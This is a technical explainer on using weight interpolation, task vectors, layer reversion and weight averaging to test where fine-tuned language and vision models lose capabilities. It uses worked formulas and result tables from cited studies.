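# Weight interpolation and task-vector negation as tests of where fine-tuning loses capabilities

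## Fine-tuning deltas, lost capabilities and what the tests ask

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which arrange their weights in a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which processes each position separately. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training.

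Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, chosen to bring out a particular behaviour, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. Developers often publish checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from the French company Mistral with 3, 8 and 14 billion weights and 26, 34 and 40 layers respectively. Each size comes as a pre-trained model, an Instruct model for chat and a Reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering.

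Fine-tuning of this kind changes the numbers and leaves the architecture alone, so every weight after it has a counterpart before it, and one can subtract. Write θ_0 for the weights of the base checkpoint and θ_ft for those of the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuning delta is

τ = θ_ft − θ_0

entry by entry: a weight that went from 0.210 to 0.213 contributes an entry of 0.003. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls the same object a task vector.

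The base checkpoint is the model that the fine-tuning under study started from, which need not be a raw pre-trained model. If a hospital tunes Ministral 3 Instruct on its own records, Instruct is the base. Mistral trained its Reasoning models from the pre-trained checkpoint, not from Instruct, so subtracting Instruct from Reasoning gives the weight changes from Reasoning's training minus those from Instruct's chat training.

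Once one has τ, one can put back any share of it:

θ_edit = θ_0 + m ⊙ τ

Here m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each weight, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Setting every entry of m to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting every entry to 0 gives the base model. If every entry has the same value α, the result interpolates between the two. Setting m to 0 for one layer and 1 everywhere else reverts that layer to its base values. Setting it to 1 for one layer and 0 everywhere else grafts that layer's part of the delta into the base model. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, reverted the weights that had changed most and found that up to 90% of the updates could be undone without harming question answering. Negation does not fit the formula, because it subtracts a multiple of some task vector v, often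 from a separate training run, to weaken the behaviour on which v was trained.

### Three losses

People make these edits because fine-tuning tends to cost something. Three cases recur below.

The first is a model that no longer answers questions it could answer before. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Qwen model on a set of questions, half of which it could not answer beforehand. Its accuracy on other facts, which it had reliably recalled before, fell by about 15 points from an early peak.

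Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added 1,000 harmful prompts, paired with model refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions. The tuned models refused most harmful prompts, but also more than 20% of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "How to kill a python process".

The remaining case is verbosity. When Mistral's developers added long worked reasoning to the training data of their chat model, its science and maths scores rose, but it also began to produce internal monologues and backtrack. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models sometimes write tens or even hundreds of times more than ordinary models on trivial problems, for little gain.

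In all three cases, the fine-tuning also produced the improvement its designers wanted, which is the target gain. The lost capability is whatever the base checkpoint does measurably better than the fine-tuned one, and it can have little to do with the training data. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, and its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 93.0% to 1.1%.

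### What may have happened to the capability

A drop in score from 93% to 1% does not show whether training overwrote the information in the weights or left it there but made some other change that keeps it from reaching the output. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes the second case, spurious forgetting, in a controlled setting where accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. The test was to retrain the model briefly on half of the old data and measure its accuracy on the other half. That accuracy should return to near 100% if the model had kept the old facts, and be near zero if it had lost them.

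Researchers can look for hidden knowledge by editing weights as well as by retraining. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) recovered old facts by removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix. Something similar may hold for refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still detect harmful requests from a tuned model's internal signals, although the model refuses them less reliably.

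The damage may come from a few layers, heads or directions in the delta, or build up from small changes across the network. If it is concentrated, reverting the right few parts should restore most of the capability, and reverting others should do almost nothing. If it is spread out, reverting each part restores only a little, so reverting a few is not enough.

For anyone who wants to repair a model, probably the most important disagreement is whether the same weight changes cause both the lost capabilities and the gain on the target task. Abro and Tahir think the two are largely separable. They model the delta of each weight matrix as a structured part that carries the new task, plus a noise-like residue from thousands of small training steps that does the collateral damage and can be filtered out. Lu and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite for refusals. In their analysis, a training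 step on one prompt changes the model's response to another roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts' gradients (the directions in which training would move the weights). Harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful have very similar gradients, and ordinary safety training leaves that similarity about the same. A step that teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts therefore also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless ones, and there is no separate bad change to remove.

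Whether the loss can be separated from the gain can depend on what counts as the gain. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, the model learned the question-and-answer format and kept 93% accuracy on held-out facts it already knew, compared with 78% when all weights were trained. But it learned only 1% of the new facts. Freezing weights therefore separated the loss from the gain if the purpose was to teach the format, but if the purpose was to teach the new facts, it avoided the loss by giving up the gain. Adding a penalty for drifting from its earlier predictions let the same model learn the new facts and still keep 91% accuracy on the known ones. Loss and gain were thus coupled under the usual way of training but not under every way, and editing a finished delta can only provide evidence about the delta that training produced.

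A result on one of these distinctions does not settle the others. For example, a loss can be hidden and still be spread over every layer, or it can be concentrated in one place that also accounts for the whole gain on the target task.

### Moving weights back, and measuring how far they moved

One way to look for the damage is to measure how far each layer moved, for example by the L2 norm of τ's entries in that layer. This takes minutes and needs no test questions, but it gives only a correlation, because fine-tuning changes many weights at once and some of those changes are unrelated to the lost capability.

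A little calculus shows what the distance leaves out. Let F be a smooth measure of recall, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. Setting a group P of weights in the fine-tuned model back to their base values changes F by approximately

−Σ_{p∈P} τ_p · ∂F/∂θ_p

where the derivative is the sensitivity of recall to weight p. The distance uses the size of τ_p and drops the sensitivity. A layer can move a long way in directions that hardly affect recall, or a short way in one that matters a great deal. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use a sum of this form to shortlist components when there are too many to test one by one, and check the top candidates by actually swapping the weights, since the approximation is reliable only for small changes.

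In practice, the size of a layer's weight change does not always match its effect on the model's behaviour. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found the largest weight changes in the top layers, yet tuning only the middle layers gave better maths scores than tuning all of them. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which compares two versions of a code-writing model, the weight change is spread fairly evenly over 64 layers, but swapping the middle 32 reproduces nearly the whole difference in behaviour. A similar mismatch appears when change is measured in the model's internal signals instead of its weights. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found little relation between the layers where attention patterns and representations changed most and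 the layers that held the components important for the task.

Reversion is an intervention on the fine-tuned model. An experimenter resets layer 12, for example, to its base values and reruns the recall test with every other weight, the test questions and the sampling settings unchanged. If recall goes up, the reset caused the increase, because nothing else differed between the two runs. This conclusion applies to layer 12 combined with the other tuned layers, a set of weights that was never trained together. The increase also doesn't by itself show that the knowledge was hidden in the fine-tuned model, because the base weights may have restored a fact that fine-tuning had erased.

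### Editing weights and patching activations

Activation patching is an older interpretability method that resembles these interventions on weights. It acts on activations, the internal signals a model computes while processing an input, which change with every prompt while the weights stay fixed. Researchers record a component's activations in one run, copy them over the same component's activations in another run, and observe the output. They usually run one model on two inputs, a clean prompt and a corrupted one. To compare checkpoints, they run both checkpoints on the same prompt and copy activations from one into the other. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, the study of the intermediate steps through which a cause acts, while interventions on weights form a separate line of work.

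Activation patching and weight edits can trace a lost capability to different layers. Suppose fine-tuning changed only layer 5 of a model, and layer 20 passes on what layer 5 computes. Copying layer 20's activations from the base model into the tuned one may well restore recall, because those activations already reflect the base version of layer 5. Reverting layer 20's weights does nothing, because its part of the delta is zero. Patching can therefore identify any layer the relevant signal flows through, while a weight edit identifies only those where training made a change that matters.

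Sun and colleagues built their method around this difference. They move the weights of a single head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model and measure how much of an internal "instruction" signal appears. Many of the parts whose weights help create that signal are in the shallow layers. Heads in the middle layers gather the signal and pass it to later parts, which turn it into a response, so patching alone could have made the middle heads look like the source.

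In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) copied the activations of just five out of 408 components from a tuned model into its base. This recovered 93% of the tuned model's improvement on a general-knowledge test, measured by the probability of the reference answer, but only 34% on maths word problems. Asiaee then trained small add-on updates in the blocks that this patching had identified. On the maths problems, these did slightly worse than updates in randomly chosen blocks. The result is a reason not to treat a map of activations as a map of the delta, but it is not decisive, because the blocks were chosen using attention heads alone, even though feed-forward blocks had also ranked high.

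Editing the weights also produces an ordinary checkpoint that researchers can test on every benchmark, including those for the target task, whereas a patch lasts for only one run and requires both models to be available.

### Recovery

To compare edits one needs a common scale. Recovery is the fraction of the lost score that an edit brings back:

recovery = (edited − fine-tuned) / (base − fine-tuned)

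If a hypothetical model's recall is 60% in the base checkpoint, 45% after fine-tuning and 55% after an edit, the edit has restored 10 of the 15 lost points, so recovery is 10/15, or two thirds. A negative value means that the edit made performance worse, and a value above 1 means that the edited model beats the base. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better. Abro and Tahir's Qwen model refused 2.8% of safe prompts before tuning on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, and 15.6% afterwards. Their repair reduced this to 4.0%, so recovery is (4.0 − 15.6) / (2.8 − 15.6), or about 0.91.

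On its own the number is close to worthless, because there is a trivial way to maximise it. Put every weight back and recovery is 100%, with the fine-tuning gone. So any report of recovery needs the target gain beside it. Suppose that in the same invented example fine-tuning raised the score on its target task from 30% to 70%:

| Model | Recall | Recovery | Target score | Target gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
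| Base | 60% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned | 45% | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Edit A | 55% | 67% | 66% | 90% |
| Edit B | 55% | 67% | 44% | 35% |
| Full reversion | 60% | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Edits A and B have the same recovery, but A is evidence that much of the loss is separable from the gain, while B looks more like a partial return to the base model. The last column is the share of the fine-tuning gain that each edit keeps, (edited − base) / (fine-tuned − base). Abro and Tahir apply that formula to side benefits of fine-tuning on other benchmarks, but for the target task they divide the edited score by the fine-tuned one. This simpler ratio overstates how much of the gain is kept. In this example, full reversion to the base would score 30/70, or 43%, despite keeping none of the gain.

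Measuring refusal behavior requires the refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that never refuses makes no errors on the harmless ones. Together, these rates describe the model's refusal calibration.

The recovery fraction is unstable when the loss is small. If fine-tuning cost only two points of recall, one point of noise in the edited model's score shifts recovery by 50 percentage points. Abro and Tahir count a benchmark as damaged only if its score fell by at least three points, about three times the drift they measured between repeated runs. They also analyze each benchmark separately, because an average can hide a large drop on one benchmark when others improve. Fine-tuning improved 55 of their 126 combinations of model, training task and benchmark and damaged 30.

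Edits unrelated to the cause of a loss can still recover some of it. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) fitted a fixed correction to the output probabilities of 14 tuned or further-trained models without changing their weights. The correction undid up to 36% of the increase in their prediction error on web text, but the same kind of correction also undid 29% in a simulated model with purely random damage. A recovery figure therefore needs a control, ideally an edit of the same size in an arbitrary place. When Palit and colleagues ran such a control by removing a random direction of equal size from each weight change, recall of the old facts stayed at its level after fine-tuning.

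## Interpolating between two checkpoints and averaging several

The simplest edit keeps the same share of the delta in every weight:

θ(α) = θ_0 + ατ = (1 − α)θ_0 + αθ_ft

At α = 0.5, for example, every weight is halfway between its base and fine-tuned values. Interpolation needs no training. An experimenter writes out a checkpoint for each of, say, eleven values of α, scores each one on the lost capability and on the target task, and plots both scores against α. Plotting the two scores against each other also shows how much of the target gain is lost for each point of recovery. An experimenter who reports a best α should choose it on one set of questions and score it on another, because the highest of eleven noisy scores is on average too high.

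A natural baseline for the plot is to keep both checkpoints and answer each question using the fine-tuned model with probability α and the base model otherwise. The expected score on any test is then (1 − α) times the base score plus α times the fine-tuned score, which is a straight line between the endpoints. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) compares its interpolated models with this line, since anyone can reach it without merging anything. Choosing randomly between the checkpoints recovers a fraction 1 − α of the lost score and keeps a fraction α of the target gain, so the two fractions always add up to 1. An interpolated model is interesting to the extent that its two fractions add up to more than 1.

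### Linear mode connectivity

Models interpolated between two checkpoints may not work. A network passes its inputs through many layers of multiplications and nonlinear functions, so its output is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one.

Interpolating between two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. It computes |x| with weights 1 and −1, and also with weights −1 and 1, because the two units have only swapped weights. Halfway between these two networks, both weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every x.

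Large networks that start from different random weights differ in the order of a great many units, so the 17th unit of a layer in one network need not do the same job as the 17th unit in the other. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that this mismatch causes most of the rise in loss when interpolating between such networks, and that after a suitable reordering of units, most trained solutions could be linearly interpolated without a rise in loss.

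Two sets of weights have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. The usual measure is the barrier, the largest amount by which the loss rises above the baseline:

barrier = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_0) − αL(θ_ft) ]

As Wortsman and colleagues recount, Frankle and colleagues found that interpolating between two networks with separate random starts gave a classifier no better than chance, whereas networks that had shared the first part of their training were connected. Neyshabur and colleagues then fine-tuned one pre-trained model twice and found that the results were connected too. A base checkpoint and its fine-tuned descendant share all their training up to θ_0, so one would hope that they are also connected. However, the original definition of connectivity concerns two endpoints that are about equally good at one task, while here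 the endpoints differ on purpose. A suitable test here is whether each score stays on or above its baseline, and Wortsman and colleagues found that it did for every α on all six of their main test sets.

Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, directly compared interpolation between related and unrelated language models. For the unrelated pair, they used DistilGPT-2, a small six-layer model, and GPT-C4, which they trained from scratch with the same architecture on C4, a large collection of web text. Every interpolated checkpoint between these two models failed at basic language modelling. Grammar scores peaked at the endpoints and were poor in between. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose over much of the path, and wherever it fell below the endpoints, the generated text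 had become repetitive. For the related pair, they fine-tuned two GPT-2 Large models from the same checkpoint, one on positive and one on negative film reviews. These produced fluent text at every point on the line between them.

Rofin and colleagues attribute the success to the delta being short. If τ is small, the first-order approximation that gave the effect of reverting a group of weights also applies to scaling the whole delta by α, so each score changes roughly linearly with α. A longer delta adds some curvature. Under the same approximation, mixing weights should do about the same as mixing the models' outputs, and in their sentiment experiment the two methods gave nearly identical curves for α between 0 and 1. They also found that fine-tuning moved DistilGPT-2's weights much less than the distance between DistilGPT-2 and GPT-C4. But GPT-C4 is both far away and made of units that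 have no reason to line up with DistilGPT-2's, so the failure doesn't show which of these matters more.

Starting from the same weights does not guarantee connectivity either. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a way to fine-tune the image model CLIP on partly masked images. After this tuning, the middle of the line was no longer close to the best choice. The paper suggests that the tuned weights may have left the low-loss region shared by the pre-trained model and most ordinary fine-tuned models.

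When interpolation between two checkpoints is used as a test, poor recall at α = 0.5 may mean that the capability is hard to recover or that the mixed model is broken. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text at each α distinguishes these cases fairly well and takes little compute.

### Arcs, and values of α above 1

Spherical interpolation, usually called SLERP, moves along an arc. If Ω is the angle between two weight vectors a and b, the interpolated vector is

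[ sin((1 − α)Ω) · a + sin(αΩ) · b ] / sin Ω

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) is meant to preserve length. The straight-line midpoint of two equally long, perpendicular vectors is only 71% as long as either of them, while the midpoint of the arc between them has full length. This difference hardly matters between a base checkpoint and its fine-tuned version. If the delta is 1% as long as the weights, the angle between the checkpoints is at most about 0.01 radians, and the straight-line midpoint is shorter than the arc midpoint by roughly one part in 80,000. SLERP can make a real difference between two task vectors, which may well be close to perpendicular.

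Setting α above 1 exaggerates what fine-tuning did. Rofin and colleagues went past the positive end of the line from their negative to their positive model and got texts more positive than the positive model's own, while perplexity and grammar held steady at first. They had fine-tuned for only 1,000 steps at a very low learning rate, so the delta was still small even when extended. They also ran this experiment mainly between two models fine-tuned from the same base, not from a base model through its descendant. A similar test for a lost capability would check whether the score keeps falling between α = 1 and α = 1.5. If it does, the loss grows with the amount of the delta applied, but this doesn't show which weights are responsible.

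### From image classifiers to the alignment tax

Wortsman and colleagues called their procedure WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. They worked with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP can classify pictures without further training by choosing the caption that fits best. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, improves its performance on ImageNet but worsens it on related sets such as sketches, renditions and photographs of objects in unusual settings.

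| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The midpoint recovers (76.9 − 68.6) / (73.4 − 68.6), or 173%, of the loss while keeping 106% of the target gain. The return of an old ability cannot fully explain this recovery, because the base model scored only 73.4.

Averaging probably helps partly because the two models make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues checked this in a simpler case, tuning only the final layer. The output is then linear in the tuned weights, so averaging the weights is equivalent to averaging the two models' category scores. Average accuracy on the shifted test sets was 72.6% after this tuning and 75.9% at the midpoint, which was again above the base model. The two models often disagreed, and on most of the shifted sets the base model was more confident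 and its prediction prevailed more often. On ImageNet itself, the tuned model's prediction prevailed more often. A good midpoint can therefore come from combining two models' predictions as well as from undoing damage from fine-tuning, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

They also found that two training runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten ended up 0.3 points apart on ImageNet, the target task, but as much as 8 points apart on the shifted sets. The loss on the shifted sets would have been almost impossible to detect from ImageNet accuracy alone.

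Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) extended the method to language models in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score highly under a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The alignment tax is the loss of other abilities that this training causes. Their base checkpoint was an instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B. In each round of their version of RLHF, the model wrote several answers to every prompt and was then trained on the ones the reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation declined steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

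They compared interpolation with early stopping, penalties for moving away from θ_0, low-rank updates, and a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions. All of these reduced the loss of old abilities but also lowered the reward somewhat. At a given level of reward, interpolation preserved more of the old abilities than nearly every alternative. Replaying pre-training text during RLHF did worse than interpolation on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data.

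Lin and colleagues then split the 26 layers into input (1 to 8), middle (9 to 17) and output (18 to 26) parts. They averaged one part at a time with its base version and left the other two fully tuned. The trade-off differed a good deal between the parts, and averaging the input part improved both the reward and the old abilities.

They again explain this by pooling. In a simplified model, two classifiers each rely on n weak features, share n_o of them, and each feature fails with probability p. If the two tasks are similar, averaging the classifiers raises accuracy from F((1 − p)√n) to F(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + n_o)), where F is an increasing function. The quantity inside F grows by a factor of √2 if the classifiers share no features, because independent features seldom fail together, and stays the same if they share all of them. If the tasks are unrelated, averaging does not help in this way.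 Early layers compute what many tasks need, such as good word representations, so the argument predicts that averaging should help most there. This fits their results, although the proof covers a single-layer classifier and not a transformer.

Because the layers behaved differently, the method uses a separate ratio for each part of the model, α_1 to α_K, instead of a single α. It searches for the ratios that give the highest reward while keeping their mean at a chosen α. The search doesn't use the benchmarks for the old abilities, so it can't fit to them. Dividing the model into three parts worked best. With six or nine parts, the search found higher reward but reading comprehension declined, which looks like overfitting.

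For practical use they recommend α = 0.2, which keeps only a fifth of the delta. They tried layer-dependent ratios with that mean on Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model that other developers had trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers:

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
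| With layer-dependent averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |

The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference model's. The target score rose after four fifths of the training was undone, so the training seems to have gone too far by this measure. But the differences are small, and the table has no row for the checkpoint before preference training, so it doesn't show how much was recovered. Lin and colleagues write that the tax doesn't disappear entirely.

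### Interpolation as a probe of reversibility

Both of these projects wanted a better model. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used the same line for a diagnostic purpose, to find out whether a decline during training could be reversed. They fine-tuned a CLIP-style model on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of birds, and tested it on CUB and on 348 categories of birds from another collection, NABirds, that do not occur in CUB. The test is to match a photograph to the right name. In the run that trained on names only, the results were:

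| α | CUB (target) | NABirds (held out) | Target gain kept | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 82.9% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 90.9% | 83.6% | 91% | 106% |
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 82.3% | 118% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 91.4% | 78.1% | 115% | 57% |
| 1 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 100% | 0% |

The deployed model had lost more than 11 points of accuracy on the held-out birds. The midpoint model recovered nearly all of that, scoring 82.3% against the deployed model's 71.6%, and its accuracy on the target birds was if anything slightly higher. In a second run, with descriptions as well as names in the training text, accuracy on the held-out birds also fell, from 83.0% before tuning to 76.0% after, and was 82.0% at the midpoint.

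Each run used a single random seed, one model and one training set, so we don't know how much the result would vary. The "target gain kept" column is also sensitive to noise. The whole gain was only 2.2 points, so half a point of noise would move that column by more than 20 percentage points. The recovery column is less sensitive because it is based on a much larger difference.

Onda and colleagues conclude that such a decline need not be irreversible. Setting α to 0 always restores the base model, so their result is informative only because the recovery of 94% did not require giving up the target gain. As with any reversion, this does not show whether the deployed model still contained the knowledge of the other birds.

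Another of their measurements is more informative on that question. In two other runs on the same birds, they left out the names and assigned each photograph to the category whose other photographs it most resembled in the model's own image representation. This assigned about 91% of the held-out bird photographs correctly before tuning and about 88% at deployment. The image representation still separated those birds nearly as well, so a good part of the problem in these runs was probably in connecting the pictures to their names.

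The midpoint can also score higher than both endpoints. On a harder test, where the text describes a bird's features without naming it, the first run scored 13.9% on held-out birds before tuning, 13.7% at deployment and 15.1% at the midpoint. The score had risen during training and then fallen back, so comparing only the endpoints shows almost no loss. Interpolation recovered part of that gain over the base checkpoint.

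More extensive evidence, with five seeds, comes from object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) tuned detectors on narrow sets of categories and then measured the share of objects outside those categories that still received a box. For one detector, under a strict overlap criterion, this share fell from 90% to 38%. Mixing back a quarter of the pre-trained state (α = 0.75 in the notation used here) raised the share in every combination they tried of three architectures and two domains, and reduced target accuracy by at most 2.47 points.

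Besides weights, the checkpoints of some vision networks contain running averages of activations, which the network uses to normalise later inputs and which gradient steps don't update. In the one architecture where Bui and colleagues separated these averages from the weights, the repair worked through the averages. Re-estimating them on the new domain, as practitioners commonly do, left target accuracy about the same but lost 2.2 to 4.8 points of the coverage. Ordinary language transformers normalise each token separately and store no such averages, so τ is the whole difference between their checkpoints.

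### Two losses on one weight

It is tempting to read a result like the one for the birds as evidence that the new skill and the old one live in different places. A model with a single weight x shows why this doesn't follow. Let the loss on the target task be (x − 1)² and the loss on the old capability x². The base checkpoint is x = 0, where the old capability is perfect, and fine-tuning moves the weight to x = 1, where the target task is. Interpolation sets x = α, which gives

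target gain kept = 1 − (1 − α)²

recovery = 1 − α²

At the midpoint both are 75%, well above the 50% that the coin toss would give. The two tasks still conflict completely, because they require different values of the same number, and any step between 0 and 1 that helps one hurts the other.

A second model has two weights, x and y, with target loss (x − 1)² and old-capability loss y². Fine-tuning moves both weights from 0 to 1. The change in x produces all of the target gain, and the change in y only damages the old capability. Interpolation sets x = y = α, which gives the same two loss curves as the one-weight model. But in the two-weight model, setting y back to 0 and leaving x at 1 fully restores the old capability and keeps all of the target gain. No edit to the one-weight model can do this. Uniform interpolation scales every weight change by the same factor, so it cannot be used to distinguish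 the two models, and a good midpoint does not show that the two abilities are stored separately.

The midpoint does so well because of the shape of the losses. Fine-tuning usually ends near a minimum of the target loss, where the loss is flat, so a small step back toward the original weights barely raises it. The loss on the old capability is not at its minimum there, so the same step lowers it right away. In the one-weight model, going back by a tenth, to α = 0.9, gives up 1% of the target gain and recovers 19% of what the old capability had lost. Interpolation should give a similar result whenever training has roughly converged, however entangled the two abilities are.

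A higher midpoint score would not make the inference safe either. With fourth powers in place of squares, (x − 1)⁴ and x⁴, a single shared weight gives 94% on both counts at the midpoint, the same recovery that Onda and colleagues measured. Even a target score above 100% is compatible with one shared weight, if training went past the value that is best on new test questions. Nor does a poor midpoint show that the abilities share weights. With losses |x − 1| and |y|, the interpolated models fall exactly on the coin-toss line, although the two abilities use separate weights and reverting y alone would repair all the damage.

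A good midpoint shows that a checkpoint between the two models can keep most of both abilities, so the target gain reached there doesn't require the full loss. The midpoint also serves as a baseline for more selective edits. Choosing particular layers to revert adds nothing unless the result is better than that of a uniform α with the same target score.

Training can also reach a better trade-off than those along the line. In *Soup to Go*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 20 food-recognition tasks in sequence and averaged its weights with those of a checkpoint from the earlier tasks, both during training and at the end. Accuracy on the old tasks jumped at each averaging step, before the model saw any old data again. Averaging several times near the end of each task gave higher final accuracy across all tasks than averaging once after training. Training between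 the averaging steps evidently found weights off the straight line, so the trade-off along that line is specific to one delta, not inherent to the two tasks.

### Averaging several runs

Interpolation combines a model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint. One can also average the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base. *Model soups* (2022) gives the standard recipes. A uniform soup is the plain average of all the fine-tuned models' weights, which works badly if one of the models is bad, for instance because of a poorly chosen learning rate. The greedy soup avoids this problem by ranking the models by accuracy on a validation set, starting with the best, and trying each of the others in turn. It keeps a model only if adding it to the average improves accuracy on that set. The greedy soup therefore can't do worse on the validation set than the best single model. Both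 methods produce a single checkpoint that takes no more compute to run than one of the original models.

As a test of where a loss comes from, the uniform soup is the more useful of the two, because the greedy soup selects its members by their scores. Suppose one fine-tunes the same base n times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples. Write the delta of run i as a part that all runs share plus a part of its own:

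τ_i = s + e_i

Here s is the average delta over all the runs one might have made, so the e_i average to zero. The soup's delta is then

(1/n) Σ τ_i = s + (1/n) Σ e_i

Averaging n runs leaves s unchanged. If the run-specific parts e_i are independent, the inner products between different e_i are zero on average, so the expected squared norm of their mean is a single run's value divided by n. With four runs, the squared norm of the run-specific part falls to a quarter and its length to half.

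To see what this does to a capability, one has to go one step beyond the linear approximation. To first order the e_i do no harm on average, since one run's bad luck is another's good luck. The harm comes from curvature: near a good solution, scattering the weights in random directions makes things worse whichever way they go. This damage grows with the square of the displacement, so the soup has only 1/n of it. If A is the damage from the shared part and B the average damage from the scatter, then

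loss of a single run ≈ A + B

loss of an n-run soup ≈ A + B/n

If single runs lose 12 points of recall on average and a soup of four loses 6, then B is 8 and A is 4, and a soup of eight should lose about 5 points. Making that larger soup tests whether the approximation holds.

A soup thus tests whether the capability loss is common to all runs. If the loss survives averaging, the data and training objective cause it in every run. If it shrinks as n grows, it came largely from random differences between runs. One would expect it to shrink if Abro and Tahir are right that a noise-like residue of many small training steps causes the collateral damage, at least for the part of that residue that differs between seeds.

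The test needs a control, because a soup lies closer to the base checkpoint than its ingredients do, and interpolating a single run to that distance would also recover something. That interpolated run is the control. Suppose the shared part s has squared norm 1 and each run-specific part has squared norm 3. A single run's delta then has squared norm 4 and a four-run soup's has 1.75, so the control uses α = √(1.75/4), or about 0.66. If the soup and the control recover the same amount, the result is no evidence about what the runs share. If the target gain comes from s, the soup should keep more of that gain, because it retains all of s while the control retains about two thirds.

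Comparing two runs' deltas gives an estimate of the size of the shared part without any test questions. Their inner product is on average the squared norm of s, so their cosine similarity is roughly the shared fraction of a delta's squared norm, which is a quarter in this example.

The largest recent evaluation of merging used much more varied ingredients. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Their formula for the simplest method adds up the deltas, though their discussion describes it as effectively averaging them. The table gives the average change in accuracy against the base model, in points.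 The bottom row is a curve of the form a − b/n, with a and b set so that it passes through the first and last measurements:

| Models merged | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change | −1.11 | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.74 | +0.87 | +0.93 | +1.02 |
| 1.21 − 2.32/n | −1.11 | +0.05 | +0.63 | +0.83 | +0.92 | +0.98 | +1.02 |

Only a quarter of the single fine-tuned models beat their base. Averaging two of them removed nearly all of the average drop in performance, and every merge of six or more beat the base. The measurements follow the 1/n pattern quite closely, which suggests that most of the damage was specific to each checkpoint and that the changes they shared were mildly useful. Moving closer to the base cannot be the whole explanation, because that would at most restore the base model's performance.

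The 12 checkpoints are not repeat runs, however. For the smallest Llama they include models for mathematics, for coding, for safety and for several languages, so the "run-specific" part contains each model's entire speciality as well as its accidents. Another method in the evaluation, Model Stock, gives a hint of how little they share. It multiplies the average delta by

t = n cos θ / (1 + (n − 1) cos θ)

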